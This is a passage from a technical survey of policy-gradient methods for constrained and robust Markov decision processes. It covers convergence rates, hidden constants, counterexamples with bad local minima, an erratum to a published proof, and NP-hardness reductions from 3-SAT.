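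Ying and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach for CMDPs, using Nesterov acceleration to speed up the multiplier, and proved a rate of ε⁻² under coverage, according to Lu and colleagues. The October 2026 paper removes the coverage assumption and replaces acceleration by a quadratic term (μ/2)λ². Its multiplier update is

λ_{t+1} = Proj((1 − βμ)λ_t + β(J_1(π_t) − b_1))

Lu and colleagues choose τ and μ of order ε. The smoothed dual function has curvature of at most order 1/τ, and the quadratic term makes the curvature at least μ. Gradient steps on such a function take about 1/(τμ) = ε⁻² iterations. Without the quadratic term, the rate is ε⁻⁴.

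This method is bilevel because each multiplier update runs an inner loop that solves an entropy-regularised MDP. The inner loop uses a natural policy gradient method that converges linearly, so it needs about log(1/ε) steps per multiplier update. At the largest permitted step size, the new policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(−Q̃(s, a)/τ).

Lu and colleagues also analyse the version with a single policy step per multiplier update, which is an ordinary primal-dual loop. In this version, the policy lags behind the solution for the current multiplier. Each policy step multiplies the lag by at most (1 + γ)/2, and each change in the multiplier adds an amount proportional to β/(1 − γ)², so the lag stays small if β is small enough.

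A lag of order β causes an error of order β/τ in the multiplier's gradient. Because the pull μ is weak, this grows to an error of order β/(τμ) in the multiplier λ. The policy responds steeply to λ, which multiplies the error by another 1/τ. With τ and μ of order ε, the final error is of order β/ε³, so β must be about ε⁴ to keep that error of order ε. The number of steps is then about 1/(βμ) = ε⁻⁵.

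Solving the initial problem accurately first, which takes about log(1/ε) steps, improves this rate. Once the policy is close to its target, each policy step squares the lag, up to constants, instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor. With K policy steps per multiplier update, the rate becomes ε^(−(2 + 3/2^K)). The exponent of 1/ε is 3.5 for K = 1, 2.75 for K = 2 and about 2.4 for K = 3, so most of the benefit of the inner loop comes from its first few steps.

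In a one-state problem, the action has no effect on later states, so a single step at the largest step size gives the exact solution for the current multiplier. The single-loop method is then identical to exact dual descent, so a test on a bandit does not show how well the policy keeps up with the changing multiplier in a problem with many states.

After the loop ends, the algorithm fixes the final multiplier, runs about log(1/ε) more policy steps from the original starting policy, and returns the resulting policy rather than the loop's last one. Ding and colleagues regard policies produced by such a subroutine as a weaker result than convergence of the training run itself. The difference hardly matters for deployment, because the algorithm still returns a single policy with its own guarantee.

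These theorems do not include a coverage assumption because they assume exact Q-values for every state and action. As with NPG-PD, exploration remains a problem when Q has to be estimated.

### Quadratic penalties and the augmented Lagrangian

Penalising only the multiplier, with a quadratic term of weight ω, gives the same problem as a fixed squared penalty on the constraint violation with weight 1/(2ω). For a policy whose excess over the limit is e, the maximum of λe − (ω/2)λ² over non-negative λ is e²/(2ω) when e is positive and zero otherwise. For small ω, both methods leave the one-state policy over its limit by ω.

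Wolf and colleagues drop the multiplier, so there is no second variable to cause cycling. They use the squared penalty directly, with a weight of order 1/ε to keep the remaining constraint violation of order ε. The penalised objective is convex in the occupancy measure, which lets them prove that the last policy converges. However, the large weight makes the objective steep, so the method needs steps of order ε and about ε⁻² iterations.

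Each iteration also needs about ε⁻⁴ episodes. The gradient of a squared penalty is the product of the excess over the limit and its derivative, and estimating both factors from the same episodes creates a bias that only large batches control. The total is ε⁻⁶ episodes, or about a million for ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. The theorem concerns exploration, with the entropy of the occupancy measure as the objective. It assumes strong duality but not Slater's condition, so it allows problems in which no policy meets the limit with a margin.

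The augmented Lagrangian method combines a penalty with a multiplier, so the penalty weight β can stay fixed. In their May 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues use

J_0(π) + (β/2) Σ [max(J_i(π) − b_i + λ_i/β, 0)² − λ_i²/β²]

For fixed λ, the policy gradient of the augmented Lagrangian weights each constraint's gradient by max(λ_i + β(J_i(π) − b_i), 0), which drops as soon as the policy reduces the excess J_i(π) − b_i. In the basic primal-dual loop, the weight keeps rising until the excess is gone, and this delay causes the cycling.

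After approximately minimising this function over policies, the method updates each multiplier by

λ_i ← λ_i + (β/2) · max(J_i(π) − b_i, −λ_i/β)

The second argument of the maximum keeps a multiplier from falling by more than half in one update, even when its limit is very slack.

With β = 10 and λ = 0, the one-state policy is p = 0.6. The next two policies are 0.55 and 0.525, and the excess over 0.5 keeps halving at each update. At the best multiplier, λ = 1, the Lagrangian is flat, and the quadratic term gives it a unique minimum at p = 0.5, so there is no bias to trade off against accuracy.

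Each subproblem is non-convex in the policy but convex in the occupancy measure, so under coverage its stationary points are optimal. Lu and colleagues prove that ε⁻² multiplier updates are enough if the t-th subproblem is solved to within order 1/t². A solver whose error falls like 1/k after k steps needs about t² steps at update t. Adding these up over ε⁻² updates gives the total of ε⁻⁶ gradient evaluations that they report for the tabular method.

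### C-PG and deterministic policies

An engineer may want a controller that always responds to the same state in the same way, for reasons of reliability and traceability. Most of the theorems above return random policies. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, train a random policy and then remove its randomness. Their algorithm, C-PG, comes from a 2024 conference paper by most of the same group. It handles several limits and continuous states and actions, and it regularises only the multipliers:

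θ ← Proj(θ − ζ_θ ∇L_ω(θ, λ))

λ_i ← Proj(λ_i + ζ_λ (J_i(θ) − b_i − ωλ_i))

The multiplier update uses the new policy parameters θ. For exact gradients, Montenegro and colleagues set the multiplier step size ζ_λ to 1/ω. This cancels the old multiplier, leaving λ_i = max(J_i(θ) − b_i, 0)/ω, so C-PG becomes gradient descent on the squared-penalty objective. The multiplier depends on its previous value only when the gradients are noisy and ζ_λ must be small to average out the noise.

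Some methods reach a deterministic policy by starting from a parameterized controller that maps each state to one action. Training adds zero-mean noise either to every action or, once per episode, to the controller's parameters, and the noise is removed afterward. If each expected cost changes by at most L times the size of the change in the parameters, then removing parameter noise of variance σ² in each of d dimensions changes each expected cost by at most Lσ√d. This bounds both the loss in the objective and any new constraint violation. A smaller σ tightens the bound, but with Gaussian noise it also makes the gradient estimates more variable, because they contain the noise divided by σ².

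Montenegro and colleagues claim last-iterate convergence to the optimal deterministic policy, which can be worse than the optimal random one. Suppose an agent chooses an effort a between 0 and 1, with objective cost −a², constraint cost a and a limit of 0.5 on the expected constraint cost. The best fixed effort is 0.5, with an objective cost of −0.25. Choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability also meets the limit and lowers the expected objective cost to −0.5. The two optimal policies have equal cost when both costs are convex in the action, because replacing a random action with its average then raises neither cost.

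The main alternative for deterministic policies is D-PGPD (Rozada et al., 2025), which never adds noise during training. Montenegro et al. report that it handles a single constraint, explores only through the environment's randomness, and needs on the order of ε⁻¹⁸ samples.

### General policy classes and approximation error

Mondal and Aggarwal extend the two-sided regularisation of RPG-PD to general parameterized policies. Their method, PDR-ANPG, estimates each natural gradient from sampled episodes with an inner loop of accelerated stochastic gradient descent. Here ε_bias is the transfer error from the averaged theorems, measured in the states that the regularised optimum visits. Each step then obeys, leaving out smaller terms,

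Φ_{k+1} ≤ (1 − ητ)Φ_k + η√ε_bias

so Φ cannot be guaranteed to fall below √ε_bias/τ. The error in the costs is about the square root of this floor plus the bias τ from regularisation. The two balance when τ is about ε_bias^(1/6), and that is also the accuracy at which the guarantee stalls.

This is much worse than the term for averaged policies, which is of order √ε_bias. For ε_bias = 10⁻⁶, the error floor is 0.1 for the final policy and 0.001 for averaged policies, before constants. The proof for the final policy gives a weaker bound because stopping the cycling requires τ in the denominator.

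Mondal and Aggarwal prove a sample complexity of ε⁻⁴ when ε_bias is zero. They also give a faster ε⁻² rate for a fixed positive ε_bias, but only when ε is below ε_bias^(1/6), where more samples no longer improve the order of the total error. The tabular softmax, their example of a class with zero bias, violates their assumption that the Fisher matrix has no eigenvalue near zero. Adding the same number to all the parameters in one state leaves the policy unchanged, so the matrix has a zero eigenvalue.

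Lu and colleagues avoid the Fisher assumption by considering only log-linear policies. They use the policy's d features to choose at most d(d + 1)/2 state-action pairs in advance, then fit the Q-function on only those pairs throughout the run. The fit's worst-case error over all state-action pairs is at most about √d times the best achievable. The learner must be able to evaluate the chosen pairs even if its current policy never visits them, so in practice it probably needs a simulator that can start from any of them.

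Lu and colleagues require ε_bias to be at most of order ε⁴ and describe this as an improvement on the ε⁸ that Ding and colleagues need for log-linear RPG-PD. However, Ding and colleagues measure a squared error, so ε⁸ also corresponds to a typical error of ε⁴, and Lu and colleagues require their bound to hold at every state-action pair. The improvement is instead in the assumptions about which states the training data cover.

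### Comparing the rates

Lu and colleagues collect the published rates in one table. Besides the methods above, it includes a 2024 method by Müller and colleagues for problems with a fixed number of steps per episode. The version below also shows what each rate counts. The rates omit logarithms, except where the whole rate is a logarithm.

| Method | Rate | What it counts | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
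| RPG-PD (Ding and colleagues) | ε⁻⁶ | Gradient evaluations | Slater; sources disagree on coverage |
| OPG-PD (Ding and colleagues) | log²(1/ε) | Gradient evaluations | Slater, coverage, unique optimal state frequencies |
| Müller and colleagues | ε⁻¹⁰ | Gradient evaluations | Finite horizon; no coverage |
| Augmented Lagrangian (Lu and colleagues) | ε⁻⁶ | Gradient evaluations | Coverage; inner loop |
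| Squared penalty (Wolf and colleagues) | ε⁻⁶ | Episodes | Strong duality, invertible map to occupancy measures; entropy objective |
| C-PG, exact gradients (Montenegro and colleagues) | ε⁻² | Gradient evaluations | Gradient domination with one constant for all policies |
| C-PG, estimated gradients (Montenegro and colleagues) | ε⁻⁶ | Samples | As above |
| PDR-ANPG (Mondal and Aggarwal) | ε⁻⁴ | Samples | One limit, Fisher condition, zero ε_bias |
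| Accelerated dual descent (Ying and colleagues) | ε⁻² | Gradient evaluations | Coverage; inner loop |
| Dual descent with both regularisers (Lu and colleagues) | ε⁻² | Gradient evaluations | Slater; inner loop |
| Single loop (Lu and colleagues) | ε⁻⁵ | Gradient evaluations | Slater |
| Single loop, accurate start (Lu and colleagues) | ε^(−3.5) | Gradient evaluations | Slater |

In most of these rows, a gradient evaluation means computing an exact gradient, whereas a sample count includes the samples used to estimate the gradient. Lu and colleagues list the ε⁻⁴ of PDR-ANPG and the ε⁻⁶ of sampled C-PG in the same column as their own ε^(−3.5), but the original papers give both as sample counts, so the comparison does not establish that the new method needs less data.

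The log-linear version could need many more episodes, because it tolerates errors only of order ε⁴ in the Q-values. Estimating one value that accurately by averaging independent episodes takes about ε⁻⁸ episodes, and repeating this for ε^(−3.5) gradient evaluations brings the total to ε^(−11.5). This estimate is crude because the proof assumes every error is in the worst direction, while independent sampling errors partly cancel.

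Mondal and Aggarwal mix the units the other way. Their table of sample complexities lists ε⁻² for the dual descent method of Ying and colleagues, but Lu and colleagues list the same figure as gradient evaluations. For a cutting-plane method by Gladin and colleagues (2023), Mondal and Aggarwal list ε⁻⁴ samples, while Lu and colleagues list log(1/ε) gradient evaluations.

The tables also list different rates for C-PG. Mondal and Aggarwal, in August 2024, give ε⁻⁷ samples. Montenegro and colleagues themselves give ε⁻⁶ under the weakest form of gradient domination they consider and ε⁻⁴ under the strongest. With exact gradients, these rates become ε⁻² and ε⁻¹. Lu and colleagues list ε⁻² for tabular policies and ε⁻⁶ for general ones, which matches the 2025 paper. The ε⁻⁷ may come from an earlier version of the analysis.

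### Constants hidden in fast rates

Lu and colleagues object that the convergence rates of OPG-PD and exact-gradient C-PG depend on constants that may be unbounded. They also object that the logarithmic rate of Gladin and colleagues holds only for very small ε. The first objection is easy to check on a small example.

Suppose the one-state agent has three actions and a limit of 0.5 on the constraint cost. "Rest" has zero objective cost and zero constraint cost. "Full" has an objective cost of −1 and a constraint cost of 1. "Half" has an objective cost of −0.5 − δ and a constraint cost of 0.5. For any positive δ, the only optimal policy is to choose "half" every time. If OPG-PD starts at λ = 1 with equal probabilities of "rest" and "full", the expected constraint cost equals the limit, so λ does not change, and the combined cost of "half" is only δ lower than that of the other actions.

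Each step therefore shifts a probability of 2ηδ/3 to "half". The theorem's conditions limit η to at most 1/12 here, so reaching the optimum takes at least 18/δ steps, or 18 million for δ = 10⁻⁶. The discount factor, the number of actions, the starting distribution and the margin ξ are the same for every δ, so no formula in those quantities alone can give a linear rate, and the constant must shrink to zero with δ.

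The slow convergence does little harm in this example because the starting policy is within δ of the optimal objective. The lower bound on the number of steps needed to become ε-optimal reaches its maximum of 4.5/ε at δ = 2ε. Convergence is linear for each fixed problem, but the worst-case number of steps over the whole family grows at least as fast as 1/ε.

The known part of the constant can also make the guaranteed convergence very slow. Ding and colleagues bound the squared distance by (1 + C)^(−t), where C contains an unspecified factor c². With ten equally likely starting states, two actions, γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and an environment in which the agent can spend nearly all its time in one state, C is below 10⁻²¹ even if c = 1. The theorem then guarantees that the squared distance halves only after more than 10²⁰ steps. Polynomial rates can be more informative at any accuracy of practical interest.

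For C-PG, the hidden constant is α in the gradient domination assumption. In its simplest form, the assumption requires the size of the gradient to be at least α times the distance from the optimum, for every policy and multiplier. Montenegro and colleagues say tabular softmax policies satisfy it. In the one-state problem with λ = 0, a softmax policy has a gradient of size p(1 − p) and is 1 − p from the optimum, so the ratio is p. This ratio tends to zero as p does, so no positive α works for all p.

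Bounding the parameters restores a positive α, but α can be small. If the log-odds must stay between −R and R, the smallest ratio is about e^(−R). Approximating a deterministic policy to within ε takes R ≈ log(1/ε), which makes α about ε. Progress per step in the C-PG proof is proportional to α², so the worst-case number of steps with exact gradients rises from ε⁻² to roughly ε⁻⁴. The theorem doesn't rule out a run entering the region where the ratio is this small, though a run that starts from a uniform policy may never go near it.

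## Counterexamples and hardness proofs when the environment is uncertain

The convergence theorems for CMDPs assume one transition table, but a designer may know only that the true table is one of several. For example, a warehouse robot may have to work on dry or slippery floors, in empty or crowded corridors. Robust training aims to find a policy that does well in the worst of these environments. In this setting, gradient training can stop at a bad policy even with exact gradients, a full policy class and coverage. No efficient algorithm, gradient-based or not, solves every such problem unless P = NP.

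### Robust costs and uncertainty sets

A robust MDP replaces the transition table with an uncertainty set U of possible tables. It judges a policy by its worst-case cost,

J_{i,U}(π) = max over P in U of J_{i,P}(π)

where J_{i,P} is the ordinary expected cost in environment P. A robust constrained MDP, or RCMDP, asks for the policy that minimises J_{0,U}(π) subject to J_{i,U}(π) ≤ b_i for every i from 1 to m. A feasible policy therefore respects each limit in every environment in the set. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls this the static formulation, because nature picks the environment before the episode starts and keeps it fixed.

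The difficulty depends on the shape of U. In an sa-rectangular set, each state-action pair has its own set of possible next-state distributions, and the adversary chooses from each set independently. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses independently for each state, but a single choice determines the next-state distributions for all actions in that state. For a robust MDP without constraints, dynamic programming finds a near-optimal policy in polynomial time under either condition.

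A finite set of whole transition tables, such as {P_1, P_2}, is usually not rectangular, because the adversary cannot combine P_1's behaviour in one state with P_2's in another. Evaluating a policy's worst-case cost is still easy, because one can compute its cost in each environment and take the largest. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that for unrestricted sets, even evaluating a policy is NP-hard.

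*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) explains why researchers turned to gradient methods for RCMDPs. Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which can fail under constraints. Linear programming relies on the occupancy measure, but a policy has a different occupancy measure in each environment, and the worst case over environments is not convex. A gradient method needs only the worst environment for the current policy. If that environment is unique, the gradient of J_{i,U} is the ordinary policy gradient in that environment.

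### Different worst environments

The objective and a constraint may have different worst environments. For the warehouse robot, crowded corridors may be worst for travel time and slippery floors worst for collisions. With one limit, the gradient of the Lagrangian is then

∂L_λ/∂π(a | s) = (1/(1 − γ)) [d_0(s) Q_0(s, a) + λ d_1(s) Q_1(s, a)]

where d_0 and Q_0 come from the objective's worst environment and d_1 and Q_1 from the constraint's. The two state frequencies generally differ, so they do not factor out as they do in a CMDP, and the sum is not the policy gradient of any single MDP.

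Gradient dominance therefore no longer applies to L_λ, and strong duality can also fail, as in the example from *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization*. Kitamura and colleagues show that the loss of gradient dominance is a separate problem, because policy gradient can then fail to minimise the Lagrangian even at the best multiplier.

### A strict local minimum of the Lagrangian

The example has four states, two actions and two environments. Episodes begin in each state with probability 1/4, so coverage holds. The number δ is small and positive.

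| State and action | Objective cost | Constraint cost | Next state under P_1 | Next state under P_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_1, a_1 | δ | 1 | s_2 | s_2 |
| s_1, a_2 | 1 | −δ | s_2 | s_2 |
| s_2, a_1 | 1 | 1 | s_1 | s_2 |
| s_2, a_2 | 1 | 1 − δ | s_2 | s_2 |
| s_3, either | 1 | 0 | s_3 | s_4 |
| s_4, either | 0 | 1 | s_3 | s_4 |

The agent's actions have no effect in s_3 and s_4. These states make P_1 the worst environment for the objective and P_2 the worst for the constraint, whether the policy always plays a_1 or always plays a_2. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.075, λ = 1 and the limit set to zero for simplicity, the two policies compare as follows.

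| Policy | Worst-case J_0 | Worst-case J_1 | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a_1 | 7.44 | 9.75 | 17.19 |
| Always a_2 | 9.75 | 9.13 | 18.88 |

Always playing a_2 is clearly worse, but no small change improves it, because switching to a_1 in either state alone raises the Lagrangian. Playing a_1 once in s_1 lowers the objective cost by 1 − δ but raises the constraint cost by 1 + δ. Playing a_1 in s_2 returns the agent to s_1 under P_1, where it still plays a_2 at an objective cost of 1, so the objective cost does not fall, and the constraint cost under P_2 rises by δ.

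Making both changes improves the policy. Under P_1, the agent returns to s_1 every second step and reduces the objective cost each time. Under P_2, it leaves s_1 after one step and never returns, so it incurs the large constraint cost there at most once. But near the always-a_2 policy, the extra reduction is proportional to the product of two small probabilities, those of choosing a_1 in each state. It is therefore zero to first order and does not contribute to the gradient.

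Neither environment alone would create this trap. If P_1 were the environment for both costs, going back to s_1 would avoid a constraint cost of about 1, so playing a_1 in s_2 would help immediately. In P_2 alone, always playing a_2 is optimal.

When δ = 0, the gradients of the objective and the constraint cancel exactly at the always-a_2 policy, so the policy is stationary. When δ > 0, the policy is a strict local minimum, apart from the actions in s_3 and s_4 that have no effect. Its Lagrangian exceeds that of the always-a_1 policy by γH/4 − 3δH/4, where H = 1/(1 − γ). Kitamura and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that such examples exist for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, with a gap of at least 3γH/16, or 1.69 at γ = 0.9. That gap requires δ = γ/12, the value used above. The proof mistakenly sets δ = γ/4, which guarantees a gap of only γH/16, or 0.56 at γ = 0.9, but the conclusion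 still holds with this smaller constant.

The theorem also states that λ = 1 is the best multiplier for some limit b_1, so tuning λ does not make the inner minimisation safe.

This result shows that policy gradient can fail to minimise L_λ at a fixed multiplier λ, which is a weaker failure than a bad KKT point. The always-a_2 policy has the lowest worst-case constraint cost, 9.125. If the limit equals that value, no other policy is feasible, so always-a_2 is optimal. If the limit is looser, a primal-dual loop lowers the multiplier, and once λ falls below (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) ≈ 0.86, the policy starts to play a_1 in s_1. The example therefore invalidates convergence proofs that assume policy gradient can minimise L_λ for each λ, but it does not show that a run with a changing multiplier ends at the bad policy.

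### The epigraph form

To avoid adding the gradients, Kitamura and colleagues rewrite the problem in what optimisation textbooks call epigraph form. They give the objective a target b_0 and treat it like another limit. For a given target, the largest violation is

Δ(π) = max over i from 0 to m of (J_{i,U}(π) − b_i)

A policy with Δ ≤ 0 meets the target and every limit. The smallest target for which such a policy exists is the optimal value of the RCMDP. Raising the target never raises Δ, so bisection can find this smallest target. The resulting algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, runs as follows for costs between 0 and 1 per step.

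1. Set the target to the midpoint of the current search interval, which starts as 0 to H.
2. Minimise Δ by projected policy gradient. At each step, find the cost that exceeds its limit or target by the most, find its worst environment, and follow that one gradient. Keep the best policy found.
3. If the smallest Δ found is positive, raise the lower end of the interval to the target. Otherwise lower the upper end to the target. Go back to step 1.

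The one-state problem, with J_0 = −p, J_1 = p and a limit of 0.5 on J_1, illustrates the method in a single environment. For a target of −0.3, the best policy is p = 0.4, which puts J_0 0.1 below the target and J_1 0.1 below the limit, so the target can be lowered. For a target of −0.7, the best policy is p = 0.6, which exceeds both by 0.1, so the target has to be raised. For a target of −0.5, the smallest violation is zero, attained at the optimal policy p = 0.5. The method has no multiplier that could overshoot, and it returns one policy instead of a mixture.

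Kitamura and colleagues claimed in Corollary 1 that EpiRC-PGS finds an ε-optimal policy with on the order of ε⁻⁴ evaluations of worst-case costs and gradients, up to logarithmic factors. They assumed coverage and an uncertainty set for which these quantities can be computed. This result would have been the first such guarantee for RCMDPs. The bound on the inner loop grows as H¹⁴, so it was not a practical estimate of training time.

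The corollary rested on their Theorem 4, which says that every stationary point of Δ is a global minimum. Gradients can still conflict when two costs tie for the largest violation, although the informal argument was that following a single gradient avoids summing conflicting ones. At a tie, a step that lowers one cost raises the other, and the next step follows the other gradient. The policy can hover at a point where the two gradients cancel in some weighted average, as it does for a Lagrangian. The proof of Theorem 4 therefore had to show that every such point is optimal.

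### The step that failed

Suppose several combinations of cost and environment tie for the largest violation at a policy π. Each combination has an ordinary policy gradient, and the subgradients of Δ at π are the weighted averages of these gradients. The policy π is stationary when some weighted average has a Frank–Wolfe gap of zero.

The proof begins correctly. Each combination is the cost of an ordinary MDP, so gradient dominance applies to it. The distance of π from the minimum of Δ is therefore at most a constant times the smallest Frank–Wolfe gap among the tied gradients. The proof then replaces this number with the smallest gap among their weighted averages, which requires

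min over y in Y of max over x in X of xy = min over y in conv(Y) of max over x in X of xy

where conv(Y) contains Y and all weighted averages of its members. This is false in general. In an erratum, Kitamura and colleagues give the counterexample Y = {−1, 1} and X = [−1, 1]. For y = 1 the best x is 1, and for y = −1 it is −1, so the left side is 1. The average y = 0 makes the product zero for every x, so the right side is 0. In terms of policies, the two tied gradients each promise an improvement, but in opposite directions, and their average promises none.

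A minimax theorem shows that, at one particular x, the best average and some member of Y give the same value. The proof wrongly concludes from this that the best average must itself belong to Y. In the example, that x is 0, where every y gives the value zero, so equal values do not determine which y produced them.

The erratum states that the proof of Theorem 4 contains this error and that Corollary 1 is incorrect. The convergence theorem for the inner loop relied on Theorem 4, so it is now unproven too. The bisection is sound, since it needs only a subroutine that minimises Δ accurately. The erratum does not withdraw Theorem 1, on the trap in the Lagrangian, and the proof of that theorem does not use the false identity.

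Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023) made a similar claim for unconstrained robust MDPs, that under coverage, subgradient descent reaches a near-optimal policy for any compact uncertainty set. This claim also fails, though the error is in a different part of the proof. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) trace it to a chain of inequalities that bounds the distance from the optimum, which is never negative, by a term that is never positive when costs are non-negative. The epigraph paper had already pointed out this mistake and offered its own argument as the correction.

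These analyses still show that subgradient descent with T steps of size 1/√T finds a near-stationary policy, with a Moreau-envelope gradient of at most order T^(−1/4). For two actions and γ = 0.9, the bound falls to 1 only after about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ steps. However, a near-stationary policy is no longer guaranteed to be nearly optimal.

### A trap with full coverage

The smallest published counterexample with coverage, from Kitamura and colleagues, has three states, two actions, two environments and no constraints. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 each time it leaves the state s_+ and no cost otherwise. Episodes begin in s_1 or s_2 with probability 0.45 each and in s_+ with probability 0.1.

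| State and action | Next state under P_1 | Next state under P_2 |
|---|---|---|
| s_1, a_1 | s_1 | s_2 |
| s_1, a_2 | s_+ | s_1 |
| s_2, a_1 | s_1 | s_2 |
| s_2, a_2 | s_2 | s_+ |
| s_+, either | s_2 | s_1 |

An agent that always plays a_1 settles in s_1 under P_1 and in s_2 under P_2. It incurs a cost only in episodes that begin in s_+, so its cost is 0.1 in both environments. No policy can have a lower cost, because every policy must leave s_+. An agent that always plays a_2 also incurs a cost when it begins in s_1 under P_1, or in s_2 under P_2. Its cost is 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505 in both environments.

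Consider small deviations from always playing a_2. Let x be the probability of a_1 in s_1, and y its probability in s_2. To first order, the two costs are

J_{P_1} ≈ 0.505 − 0.04x + 7.33y

J_{P_2} ≈ 0.505 + 7.33x − 0.04y

Under P_1, playing a_1 in s_1 delays the cost by one step, which lowers it slightly because of discounting, but playing a_1 in s_2 moves the agent from a safe state to one next to s_+, possibly many times in an episode. Under P_2 the two states swap roles. The worst-case cost is the larger of the two expressions, which is at least their average, 0.505 + 3.64(x + y). Always playing a_2 is therefore a strict local minimum, except that the choice of action in s_+ does not matter, and its cost is five times the optimum.

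The identity fails on these numbers. Each environment's gradient has a Frank–Wolfe gap of 0.0405 at the bad policy. The gradient dominance constant is 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100, so the correct first step of the proof bounds the distance from the optimum by 4.05, and the true distance is 0.405. The average of the two gradients favours a_2 in both states, so its gap is zero. Replacing 0.0405 with zero in the bound would wrongly imply that the bad policy is optimal.

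Subgradient steps do not escape the bad policy. Suppose training starts there and the first step follows P_1's gradient, slightly raising the probability of a_1 in s_1. P_2 then becomes the worst environment. Its slope is much steeper, so the next step returns that probability to zero and slightly raises the probability of a_1 in s_2. The step after that reverses the roles again. Kitamura and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently small step size η, no action probability ever moves more than 3η from its value under the bad policy.

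A learner can also start far from that policy and still move towards it. If the agent plays a_1 with the same probability p in s_1 and s_2, the value equations give a worst-case cost that rises from 0.505 at p = 0 to about 1.94 near p = 0.47, then falls to 0.1 at p = 1. A learner that keeps the two probabilities equal and starts below 0.47 therefore moves towards the bad policy at p = 0. The uniform policy, a common starting point, is only just above this threshold, at p = 0.5.

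EpiRC-PGS has the same problem. Without constraints, Δ is the worst-case cost minus the target, so the inner loop's objective has the same local minimum. When EpiRC-PGS starts at the always-a_2 policy, it accepts the targets 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625, then rejects 0.3125 because it cannot get its cost below roughly 0.505. The bisection converges to about 0.505 and reports it as the optimal value.

The consequences are worse if this cost is a constraint. If its limit is 0.3, the always-a_1 policy is feasible with a cost of 0.1, but a learner at the always-a_2 policy exceeds the limit by about 0.2, and every small change increases the violation. Raising the multiplier only pushes the learner back to always-a_2 more strongly, because the constraint cost rises at a rate of at least 3.64 in every relevant direction. A learner cannot get stuck this way in a CMDP with coverage, but here a user could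 wrongly conclude that the limit is impossible to meet.

### A trap with mislabelled states

Li published another robust problem with a bad local minimum in November 2025. It has three stages. The agent chooses a row, 0 or 1, then sees a label and chooses a column, 0 or 1. The cost is the entry at that row and column of

| | Column 0 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 1 | −1 | 1 |

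Under P_1 the label shows the row the agent chose, and under P_2 it shows the other row. The policy for the second choice depends only on the label, so the agent cannot use its memory of the first choice to correct a false label.

Let q be the probability of row 1, and let a and b be the probabilities of column 0 after label 0 and label 1. The worst-case cost is the larger of

(1 − q)a + q(1 − 2b) and (1 − q)b + q(1 − 2a)

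For fixed q, this maximum is convex and symmetric in (a, b), so some best pair has a = b. The lowest cost for a given q is then the smaller of q and 1 − 2q, which rises from 0 at q = 0 to 1/3 at q = 1/3, then falls to −1 at q = 1. Always choosing row 0 and column 1 is thus a strict local minimum with cost 0, while the optimum is −1. To reach the optimum, the agent has to change its row and column together.

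Li's agent always starts at the first choice, so the starting distribution does not cover the later states. Adding a small amount of coverage would help in a single environment, but not here. Near the bad policy, the worst-case cost rises by about q plus the larger of a and b, so it increases at a positive rate in every direction. A slight change in the starting distribution changes these rates only slightly, so they stay positive and the policy remains a local minimum.

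### NP-hardness

Gradient methods can get stuck at a local minimum, but another method might still find the optimum. A proof that the problem is NP-hard is evidence that no efficient method can solve every instance. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it could be used to efficiently solve every problem in the class NP, which includes thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

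Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding an ε-optimal policy for a finite set of transition tables is NP-hard whenever

ε < γ³/(2(1 − γ))

At γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 3.65, on a scale where costs range from 0 to 10, so even a rough approximation is hard. Evaluating a policy and its subgradients is easy in these problems. The difficulty therefore comes entirely from searching for a policy.

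The proof translates the logic problem 3-SAT into a robust MDP. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three conditions, such as "x_1 is true, or x_2 is false, or x_3 is true". The translation creates one environment per clause.

1. In the environment for clause m, the agent moves from the starting state to a state for that clause.
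2. It chooses one of the clause's three variables and moves to that variable's state.
3. There it declares the variable true or false. If the answer fulfils the condition in clause m, the agent pays nothing. If not, it pays 1 per step for ever.

All the environments share the variable states, so the policy must answer x_2 the same way for every clause that contains it. If an assignment satisfies the formula, a policy that answers accordingly has a worst-case cost of zero. If no assignment does, we can round any policy to an assignment by giving each variable its more likely answer. This assignment fails all three conditions of some clause, and in that clause's environment the agent answers wrongly at least half the time. Its cost there is at least half of γ³/(1 − γ), because costs begin after three steps. A policy with a cost below the threshold would therefore show that the formula is satisfiable.

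This proof depends on the policy having no memory, because an agent that remembered which clause state it had passed through could answer each clause separately and always incur zero cost. The epigraph paper notes that policies with memory can do better in general robust MDPs, and Li points out that storing such a policy can take space exponential in the number of steps.

Rectangularity makes robust MDPs tractable without limits, but it does not rescue RCMDPs. Kitamura and colleagues prove NP-hardness for sa-rectangular transition sets combined with a finite list of cost functions, whenever

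ε < γ²/(2(2 − γ))

or about 0.37 at γ = 0.9. In this construction the adversary decides only which clause state follows the start, and everything after that is the same in all environments. The clauses are encoded in the cost functions instead, with one function per clause. Each function charges 1/(2 − γ) per step in its own clause's state, and afterwards the same amount for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. It charges nothing in the other clause states, so its worst environment is the one that leads to its own clause.

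Turning each of these cost functions into a constraint gives an RCMDP. At γ = 0.9, every limit is 8.18. If the formula is satisfiable, some policy meets every limit; otherwise, every policy exceeds at least one limit by at least 0.37. Deciding whether an RCMDP has a feasible policy is therefore NP-hard, even with a constant objective. For a CMDP, linear programming solves the same problem efficiently.

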